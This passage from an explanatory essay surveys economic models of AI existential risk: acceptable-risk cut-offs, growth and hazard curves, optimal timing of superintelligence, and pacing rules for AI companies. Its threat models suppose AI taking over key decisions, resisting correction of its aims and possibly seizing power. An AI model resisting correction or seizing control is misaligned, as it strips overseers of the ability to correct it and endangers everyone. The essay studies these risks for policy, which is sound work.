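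MacAskill now puts more trust in forecasts built from the details of a situation and less in long-run averages. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned in detail had done better on the spread of COVID-19, solar power and AI progress, and that he wished he had tracked this formally. Without a formal record, it is easy to remember the successes and forget the confident predictions that failed. He acknowledges that superforecasters don't share many of his current views. Their scepticism deserves some weight, although forecasters who habitually expect little change will score well until a large change occurs.

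Agreement among the more worried forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their estimates independently. Lifland drew on Kokotajlo's estimate in 2022 and now works with him. Lifland also contributed to the Samotsvety forecasts, and many specialists in the 2026 survey read the same researchers.

Estimates of the risk of stagnation are easier to check for consistency than estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Anyone who gives transformative AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and thinks it would prevent stagnation, has to put the chance of stagnation this century at 10 percent or less, whatever they believe about research productivity or birth rates. The same person could put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 percent or at 60 percent. Better forecasts of when AI will arrive can therefore narrow the disagreement about stagnation, but people will still disagree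 widely about catastrophe until they know more about whether they can control such systems.

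## Growth models: how technology raises and lowers existential risk

Some economists have built models to work out how high a chance of an AI catastrophe would be worth taking, a question people can ask even if they disagree about how likely one is. Others have asked whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. Their advice about AI differs, largely because they disagree about how safe the world would be without it.

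### How large a gamble is worth taking?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles I. Jones models a society in which AI makes people richer but might kill everyone. The society can stop developing AI and keep what it has gained. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Economists measure this with a number usually written *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are poor or rich. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even unlimited consumption adds only a limited amount.

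Suppose each year of AI development permanently raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Suppose they now value it at six times. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. With *γ* at 1, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as at the start and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it reaches ten after four and a half years, when people consume 57 percent more than at the start and have run a 4.4 percent risk.

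Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept for the sake of AI that does every valuable task better than people. If welfare would be *W*₀ without such AI and *W*₁ with AI that turned out well, a one-off extinction risk of *p* is acceptable when (1 − *p*) × *W*₁ is greater than *W*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

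*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁

Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption grows 1.75 percent a year without such AI, and think full automation could push growth towards 20 to 30 percent. The table applies the formula to growth of 1.75 and 20 percent, again valuing a year of life at six times initial annual consumption. These cut-offs are illustrative calculations, not Growiec and Prettner's results. A discount rate of 2 percent means welfare a year from now counts about 2 percent less than welfare today.

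| *γ* | Highest acceptable risk, discount rate 2% | Highest acceptable risk, discount rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% |

Patient people accept more risk than impatient people when *γ* is 1, because the extra growth keeps adding to welfare forever. They accept less when *γ* is above 1, because they would eventually become rich even without AI. AI would only make them rich sooner, while extinction would deprive them of a long future. Faster growth hardly changes this. With *γ* at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the cut-off would be only 7.6 percent even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight.

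Most estimates of *γ* for individuals are above 1, and Growiec and Prettner prefer values in that range. They conclude that the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk, and might not build such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. But they warn that *γ* describes how people spread their own consumption over time, and may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat a risk of extinction. They also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the real decision, and think these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

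Forecasts of AI catastrophe fall on both sides of these cut-offs. Lifland's figures imply a 44 percent chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives, which is far higher than anyone with *γ* at 1.5 or 2 would accept. MacAskill's more recent range of 1 to 10 percent includes some risks such a person would accept and some they would refuse.

### Longer lives

AI might also lengthen lives, and people who would accept little risk for extra money might accept much more for a longer life. Suppose people now alive can expect 40 more years on average, and AI would raise that to 80. If they care only about their own remaining years and value each one equally, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent, even if extra consumption is worth nothing to them.

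This conclusion ignores everyone who has not yet been born. If world population stays constant, doubling lifespans halves the number of births, so the total number of years lived doesn't change. A planner who counts every year of life equally, regardless of who lives it, would accept no extra risk to make lives longer. Whether longer lives can justify a large gamble therefore depends on whether the planner counts future people.

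### Risks that appear later

In Jones's model, the danger from advanced AI comes once, when people develop it. Growiec and Prettner add the possibility that AI serves people well at first and goes wrong years later. For example, it might damage the environment in ways that nobody foresaw and then resist attempts to correct its aims. They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain steps:

- *p*₁: such AI arrives.
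- *p*₂: it takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its aims conflict with human welfare from the start.
- *p*₄: its aims fit human welfare at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

The chance of catastrophe is then *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. If each step has a probability of one half, the total is 19 percent, and a third of it comes from AI that behaved well at first. A society that gets through the first few years of advanced AI would still face this later risk.

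Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI makes the main decisions in business and government, because people would be too slow. This makes the choice between wealth and safety unusually stark. If people could keep control and still get growth of 10 percent a year, the cut-offs for handing over control would fall sharply, because people would get most of the benefit without giving it up.

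The acceptable risk from AI also depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Growiec and Prettner's baseline has no existential risk. They say that a small constant background hazard would not change their results qualitatively if people discount the future, which is reasonable if AI leaves that hazard unchanged. With *γ* at 2 and a discount rate of 0.2 percent, a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year raises the acceptable risk only from 1.3 to 1.9 percent. But if successful AI removed that hazard forever, and nothing else could, the acceptable risk would rise to 35 percent. For a patient planner, removing the hazard can therefore matter far more than the economic gains from AI.

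### The survival formula

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner address this danger in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the 2024 version of the paper, they argue that people who want civilisation to survive should usually want faster technological progress.

They start from the hazard rate, written δ (delta). During a short time *dt*, civilisation has a chance δ × *dt* of ending, so its chance of having survived shrinks by that fraction. Repeating this over the whole period gives

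survival = exp(−∫ δ *dt*)

The integral adds up the hazard over time, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the total *cumulative risk*. A hazard of 0.2 percent a year adds up to 0.1 over fifty years, so the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or 90.5 percent. Over twenty-five years it adds up to 0.05, and the chance of survival is 95.1 percent.

The next step is to add up the hazard by level of technology instead of by date. Suppose the hazard depends only on the technology level *A*. The time that civilisation spends near each level is one divided by the speed at which it passes through, so

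∫ δ *dt* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (*dA*/*dt*) *dA*

If technology advances twice as fast through some range, civilisation faces the same hazards for half as long. In the example, the fifty years might be the time between inventing a biological weapon and inventing a reliable defence. If progress were twice as fast, the defence would arrive after 25 years and the chance of survival would rise from 90.5 to 95.1 percent.

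If technology stops for good at a level where the hazard is 0.2 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to 37 percent after five centuries and 14 percent after ten. It keeps falling towards zero, so permanent stagnation at any positive hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Starting from a safer level doesn't help if history then repeats itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again, and with enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

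These dangers are mostly man-made. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual chance of a natural disaster causing human extinction is below one in 870,000. Even at that upper limit, the chance over 100,000 years is about 11 percent. The asteroid or supervolcano described in the essay for longtermists is therefore a much weaker reason to fear stagnation than the weapons people already have.

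### Why speed can look dangerous at first

Faster progress can raise existential risk over the next few decades while lowering it over the whole future. Suppose civilisation faces a risk of 0.1 percent a year for fifty years, then 0.4 percent a year for another fifty, after which it is safe. Its chance of surviving both stages is 78 percent. If faster progress shortens the first stage to 25 years, that chance rises to 80 percent. But the chance of surviving the first fifty years falls from 95 to 88 percent, because the more dangerous stage starts sooner.

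In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of a 2019 draft pointed out that one of its graphs also seemed to show faster growth raising the risk over the first hundred years. The reader added that people worried about AI usually expect the outcome to be settled within 20 to 100 years. If advanced AI ends the dangerous period one way or the other this century, a benefit that appears only after several centuries may never come.

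Indefinite survival also requires cumulative risk to stay finite. If the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves every century, the cumulative risk is about 0.29 and the chance of surviving is 75 percent. If the hazard levels off at any positive rate, cumulative risk grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually happens, however fast technology advances.

Speed still affects when a catastrophe happens. A civilisation that stops advancing at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year lasts 10,000 years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year lasts about a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten life expectancy in this way. The case for speed therefore depends on the current danger being a temporary "time of perils", and they offer an economic reason to believe that it is.

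### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reason that richer societies can afford more safety. An *environmental Kuznets curve* describes pollution that rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *existential risk Kuznets curve*, the hazard rate likewise rises and then falls.

Technology at level *A* lets people consume an amount *A*, but they can choose to consume only a share *x* and give up the rest for safety. They might spend it on detecting new diseases, or lose it by banning a profitable but dangerous technology. The hazard rate is

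δ = constant × *A*^*a* × *x*^*b*

In the main simulation, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share of what they could, the hazard doubles. If technology stays the same and they halve that share, the hazard falls to a quarter.

A planner then chooses *x* at each date, balancing consumption against the value of the future. At first people are poor and extra consumption matters a great deal, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share for safety and the hazard falls. It falls fast enough to make permanent survival possible only if *γ* is above 1.

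Jones's trade-off depends on the same number, but with nearly opposite implications for how fast to proceed. When extra consumption quickly loses its value, people have little reason to gamble on AI to get richer. But they also have more reason to spend their growing wealth on safety, and growth then helps them survive. We can't tell from either result which effect is larger for AI, because that depends on how much safety money can buy and how soon.

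Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with *γ* at 1.5 and technology growing 2 percent a year. Year 0 is roughly 1949, and year 75 is the present, when they set the hazard at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks around year 100 and then declines, which leaves a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. Advancing all technologies together by ten years today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

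The simulation involves enormous spending on safety. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year, but people cut the share they consume by 1.2 percent a year, so consumption grows by only 0.8 percent. The hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. People still get richer, but they eventually sacrifice almost all of their potential consumption for safety. A government today seems unlikely to ask for sacrifices on this scale.

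Slow growth is very dangerous in this model. With these numbers, technology has to become 32 times as advanced to halve the hazard, which takes 173 years at 2 percent a year. Under the earlier growth equation, a 32-fold improvement takes about 820,000 years if research effort stops growing when technology is improving by 1.33 percent a year and research keeps getting harder at the assumed rate. Civilisation would almost certainly perish long before then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose *a* and *b* partly to make their graph clear, so 32 is not a measurement. But the calculation shows how stagnation can be fatal even if technology never completely stops improving.

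### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in a time of perils have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, he considers the Kuznets curve the best case for the hypothesis but finds a flaw in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model. The model treats consumption as the driver of existential risk, but the worst risks plausibly come from technology. People could consume less without making it any harder to engineer a virus, so the model gives little reason to expect that richer societies will remove the danger.

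Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model, technology itself now raises the hazard, and people lower the hazard by giving up some of the consumption that technology allows. This answers Thorstad's complaint about the form of the model, but the model still assumes that people can reduce the hazard fast enough in this way.

That assumption is *b* > *a*. Suppose technology doubles, and people keep consuming as much as before and devote the whole gain to safety. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the hazard halves. If *a* is 3 and *b* is still 2, the hazard doubles, and a catastrophe becomes unavoidable unless consumption eventually falls to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need *b* to be larger than *a* for survival to be possible, but they have no measurements showing that it is. We can't settle the matter from the history of technology either,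 since the dangers that worry people most are new or still to come.

The assumption is plausible for some dangers. Money can pay for stockpiles of masks, better ventilation and sensors that detect a new virus in sewage. It is less clear that spending could protect a society from an AI system that nobody knows how to control, because the society may lack the knowledge rather than the money. More wealth could fund research, but the research might not produce an answer in time.

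Governments also have to be willing to pay for safety. According to a comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how much their citizens consume. The model has one planner, so it leaves out arms races. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the argument by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even for a society that discounts the future in the usual way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, but think it greatly understates the total sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters.

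*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from similar models, in which richer societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. It takes this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, but grants that growth can help a society that isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would accept part of this. They say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

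### When danger comes from moving forward

The results so far concern state risk. To model step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^*ζ* but halves the time civilisation takes to cross the dangerous range, so cumulative risk is multiplied by 2^(*ζ* − 1).

Suppose crossing the range at the present speed takes ten years, with a hazard of 1 percent a year.

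| *ζ* | Chance of catastrophe at present speed | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 18.1% |

When *ζ* is 1, each new technology carries its own fixed risk, as in Jones's models, so the total risk from these technologies is the same whether they arrive quickly or slowly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes the same assumption about step risk from AI, so slowing down adds state risk unless people use the time for safety research. If *ζ* is above 1, faster development makes each step more dangerous, which could happen with AI if companies released new systems before they understood the previous ones.

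When only step risk matters, stopping completely is safest because it avoids the risk of every remaining step. But if a society will take every step anyway, delay doesn't make it safer when *ζ* is 1, and makes it less safe when *ζ* is below 1.

Good policy can make faster technological progress safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *b*/(*γ* − 1). With the numbers from their simulation, that limit is 5 instead of 1. The limit is higher because faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety that year, and the same spending protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way because it covers every laboratory at once, but protective equipment doesn't, since each laboratory has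 to buy its own. Testing AI systems seems closer to protective equipment, because each new system needs its own tests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates this benefit of speed.

### The safest speed

The 2024 version of the paper emphasises that acceleration typically lowers risk. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead look for the growth rate that minimises risk, which they find is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between getting richer faster and being safer.

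According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation makes each experiment more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A simple example shows why. Suppose crossing a dangerous range at the present speed involves a cumulative state risk of *R* and a cumulative step risk of *Q*, with *ζ* at 2. At *m* times the present speed, the total is

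*R*/*m* + *Q* × *m*

As *m* approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, so stopping is never safest. The total is lowest when *m* is the square root of *R*/*Q*.

Suppose that developing advanced AI at the present speed takes ten years and carries a step risk of 0.1, and that other dangers add a state risk of 0.1 percent a year until AI removes them, or 0.01 over the ten years. The safest speed is then about a third of the present one. Development takes 32 years at that speed, and total risk falls from 0.11 to about 0.06. Doubling the present speed would instead raise total risk to 0.205. If the state risk were 0.1 and the step risk 0.01, the safest speed would be about three times the present one.

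The 2PM post concludes from the paper that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking". That doesn't follow from the risk-minimising rate being positive, because the present rate may already be above it. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* also uses the December 2025 paper to argue that faster AI may be safer. Applying the theorem to AI would require knowing how large AI's step risk is compared with the state risk AI would remove, and how much haste adds to that step risk. The theorem is abstract and supplies neither number.

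Another objection, from a comment in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the argument for speed probably fails if the peak of risk from AI is high enough. The argument still holds in the simplest model, because a higher peak makes it more important to pass through quickly. But the comment also suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the speed of growth, which would lower the peak. If people need more time to do that, slowing down before the peak may save more lives than rushing past it.

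### Speeding up AI alone

In their result about state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, including both dangerous and protective technologies. But accelerating AI brings one technology forward, while vaccines, safety research, laws and international agreements may come no sooner than they otherwise would.

They give a counterexample of their own. Suppose the hazard is *A* × *x*, where *A* is technology and *x* now stands for protections that improve only with calendar time, following (1 + *t*)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, the hazard is (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2). Cumulative risk is finite when *k* is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. Speeding up technology by raising *k* from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes catastrophe certain when survival had been possible.

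Suppose the hazard starts at 5 percent a year and *t* is measured in years. With *k* at 0.5, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is 90.5 percent. With *k* at 1.5, the chance of survival is 40 percent after a century and 5 percent after a millennium. The technologies are the same in both cases, but in the second they arrive before the protections they need.

A more concrete example shows how accelerating AI differs from accelerating all research. Suppose that advanced AI will arrive in ten years, that researchers will find a reliable way to control it in twenty, and that it will carry a hazard of 1 percent a year in between.

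| What speeds up | AI arrives, year | Control method arrives, year | Years of danger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 10 | 90.5% |
| All research, to double speed | 5 | 10 | 5 | 95.1% |
| AI only, to double speed | 5 | 20 | 15 | 86.1% |

Advanced AI might help researchers find the control method. Suppose it doubles the speed of the remaining safety research once it arrives. If AI arrives in year 10, researchers finish in year 15, after five dangerous years. If it arrives in year 5, they finish in year 12.5, after seven and a half dangerous years. This help shortens the dangerous period in both cases, but earlier AI still means more years with a system nobody can reliably control.

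The acceleration also brings the control method two and a half years sooner. If controlled AI then ended every other existential danger, the acceleration would remove two and a half years of state risk but add as many years of danger from AI. This would be worthwhile only if the other dangers added up to more than 1 percent a year, ten times the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

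## What extra time does to the risk from AI

Speeding up AI leaves less time for the people trying to make it safe. How much this adds to the risk depends on what they would have achieved in that time. If another year of research would have cut the chance of catastrophe in half, launching a year early doubles it. If the research would not have lowered that chance, launching early adds no risk and avoids a year of other dangers.

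### When waiting helps

Suppose AI has a probability *P* of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives, and each year of safety research lowers *P* by a fraction *s* of its current value. Other existential dangers have a hazard rate of *r* a year until AI arrives, and controlled AI then removes them. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of survival as long as

*s* × *P* > *r* × (1 − *P*)

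The left side is the AI risk that research removes in a year. The right side is the risk from everything else in that year, counted only in cases where AI would have turned out well, because in the other cases civilisation is lost anyway. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the same two quantities. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

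If *P* is 20 percent and research lowers it by a tenth each year, a year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of AI risk. At the earlier illustrative hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that year of waiting adds only 0.08 points of other risk. Waiting stays worthwhile for about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 percent. But if research lowers *P* by only a thousandth each year, the first year of waiting removes just 0.02 points, so waiting adds more risk than it removes from the start. Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends on *safety productivity*, how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard from AI.

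### A point a year

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated both sides of this comparison. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about fifty years to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. If they progressed steadily, each year of research would remove one percentage point of risk.

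For the other dangers, McAleese used Toby Ord's estimates, in which the risks from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters add up to about 0.003 percent a year. A year of research would thus remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. McAleese concludes that, if these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much state risk building up. At his rate, the total over that period would be about 3 percent.

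McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. If controlled superintelligence came first, it could help people survive those other dangers, and he considers this the strongest argument for speed. But a year's delay adds only one year of exposure to them. Spread evenly over the century, 8 percent is less than 0.1 percent a year. Even if alignment took ten times as long as McAleese guessed, a year of research would reduce the risk from AI by slightly more than that.

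The risk may not be spread evenly over time. If a cheap way to make a deadly virus were likely to appear in 2032, getting controlled AI in 2031 instead of 2033 could matter a great deal. McAleese would rather slow all dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, though he expects this to be difficult to coordinate.

### People who die while waiting

McAleese leaves out ordinary deaths because they don't threaten humanity's survival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, new medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch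 would then lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

These cut-offs compare launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safer AI, the condition for waiting becomes

*s* × *P* > (1 − *P*)/40 − 1/1,400

About 2.5 percent of existing people die each year, so the loss from waiting is about 25 times as high as with an annual existential risk of 0.1 percent. The small last term accounts for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait.

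The table shows the best waiting times if research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. The last column comes from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the middle column applies the earlier condition.

| Chance of AI catastrophe at the start | Best wait, counting only other existential risk of 0.1% a year | Best wait, counting deaths of existing people |
|---|---|---|
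| 5% | 16 years | None |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 38 years | 9.4 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launching AI is longest when safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research lowers it by 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die before AI became much safer. If research lowers the risk by 50 percent a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and at 90 percent a year it is 1.7 years. Discounting the future at a rate of 3 percent changes the best choice in the slowest case from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, because the extra centuries of life gained from AI count for much less.

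Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built general AI and before they release it widely, because they could then study the real system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, and then by 25 percent over the following year. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build general AI quickly and then pause.

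Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and developers could build the system either now or in five years. Building it now and pausing for 1.3 years before launch would lower the risk to about 10.5 percent. Waiting five years to build it and then pausing would lower the risk to about 8 percent, but about 12 percent of people now alive would die in those five years. But if developers built it now and skipped the pause, they would launch at the full 20 percent risk. Hurrying is therefore good advice only if developers actually pause when they have a finished system and competitors close behind.

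The harshest criticism of the paper comes from Haggstrom, who reads it in *Full speed ahead* as a defence of accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people should tend to prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to live through a long wait. Haggstrom is 58, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and a person's preferred date also depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

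Like the earlier calculation about longer lives, this one leaves out future people. Bostrom excludes them deliberately, and says that finding the best date all things considered would require other factors too. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to cite the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. The middle column of the table is the relevant one for someone who wants civilisation to survive for as long as possible, and the best choice there is to wait for decades.

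### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

By 2026 people inside the AI industry were also asking for more time. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called We Must Pace the Frontier. According to Gan's summary, Amodei argued that slower progress could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. He also argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

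In August the AI Futures Project had suggested four ways of slowing down in the United States:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a while and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- They do AI research only with models that are, for example, nine months old.
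- Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government caps it at, for example, 1 percent a month.

These proposals use the extra time differently. Gan estimates that safety knowledge would grow at half its usual rate if a company paused and gave all its computing power to customers, and at about twice the usual rate if it instead moved the computing power from capability research into safety research. Researchers would learn more than four times as much in a month of the second kind of pause as in a month of the first.

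### Gan's model of a paced company

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can limit both the danger from AI and the length of the delay. His model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at practically every mental task.

1. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, their shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. The total doubles every six months.
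2. Capability research produces better AI, which speeds up further research. Four times as much computing power makes this research twice as fast.
3. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model safer. Putting all the computing power into safety is twenty times the usual share, but it makes *S* grow only 2.74 times as fast.
4. Each month's danger depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much safety knowledge people have:

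hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

State hazard comes from running the current model, and step hazard from moving to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both.

The regulator promises that the three leading companies together will never have more than about a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any month. It also promises that no level of AI will arrive more than twelve months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake the companies. It has to choose the rules without knowing safety productivity.

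In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at his baseline productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety. They need at least 17.2 months in total and have 30, including the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline, no rule can meet both the hazard cap and the limit on delay.

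Gan then looks for a rule under which both promises hold. The company first spends a year on safety research alone. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the other seven-eighths into safety. Both promises hold if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development with baseline productivity.

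Customers get nothing for the first thirty months but lose only 13 percent of the five-year value of AI services. Computing power keeps doubling, so most of that value comes later.

Cheaper rules are possible if the regulator can be sure that safety research is more productive.

| Rule | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises (baseline = 1) | Chance of catastrophe at baseline productivity | Loss of services over five years |
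|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | 0 |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power into safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% share for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

The inputs to these calculations are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project estimated the 18 months, the 75 percent, and the roughly one year a rival would need to catch up. It also guessed that a system of outside safety assessment would lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan derived his baseline productivity from that guess by treating the system as a twelve-month pause. At that baseline, ordinary safety research, with 5 percent of the computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard every month. So the finding that a year of intense safety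 research makes AI much safer depends on the assumption that a year of ordinary research already makes it a good deal safer.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can simply add state risk, the risk that builds up the longer a dangerous period lasts. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

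### What one year might achieve

McAleese, Bostrom and Gan imply very different benefits from the year or two that Amodei wants. The table starts with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and adds one year of delay. The last two rows scale Gan's scenario down from 75 percent to 50.

| Assumption about safety research | Risk after one extra year |
|---|---|
| McAleese: one percentage point a year | 49% |
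| Bostrom's moderate rate: 10% a year | 45% |
| Bostrom's brisk rate: 50% a year | 25% |
| Gan's baseline, usual share of computing power | 23% |
| Gan's baseline, capability research's share moved to safety | 8% |

Part of this range comes from when the extra year falls. McAleese averaged over fifty years of research, starting in 2022. Gan's extra year comes when AI can already do all software engineering and companies have far more computing power. If AI greatly speeds up safety research, a year of delay close to the arrival of dangerous systems is worth much more than a year was in 2022.

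The evidence that AI can do this is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that could do the engineering for AI research, but the papers the agents wrote failed review. Safety research may be even harder to automate. A computer can measure whether a change speeds up training, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would still behave well once it had the chance to seize power. Gan says nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

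### Speed limits that respond to evidence

It makes little sense to fix the length of a pause in advance if nobody knows how much an extra year will achieve. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study rules that change as evidence comes in. They distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. A company learns by doing when it expands a system and sees what happens, but it may be unable to undo the expansion. Some side effects take years to appear, so learning about them requires waiting, which also delays the benefits for everyone.

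The company in the model knows more than the regulator and wants to expand faster than society would like, because it suffers less from the harm or gains more from success than society does. The regulator uses public evidence to work out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, and makes that the maximum. It updates the maximum as it learns more, and the company can always go slower.

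Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company privately knows. If the company expands up to the limit, the regulator gets what it would have chosen on its own evidence. If a company this eager to expand holds back, it must see some value in waiting for more information, and its caution also benefits society. The model can also account for safety research by giving a dangerous technology some chance of becoming safe each year.

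Bostrom's calculations illustrate the benefit of responding to evidence. He adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. In one scenario, the tests let developers launch two years earlier on average, at slightly higher risk. In another, the tests delay the launch by more than a year and cut the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem doesn't determine how high a regulator should set the limit. That still depends on judgments about how dangerous AI is and how productive safety work is. The model also includes only one company, and a limit that would be ideal for that company could fail if a foreign competitor had no limit.

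### Rivals

The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If safety research were half as productive as in Gan's baseline, companies that kept to his monthly cap would fall 25 months behind schedule, and the rival would overtake them long before then.

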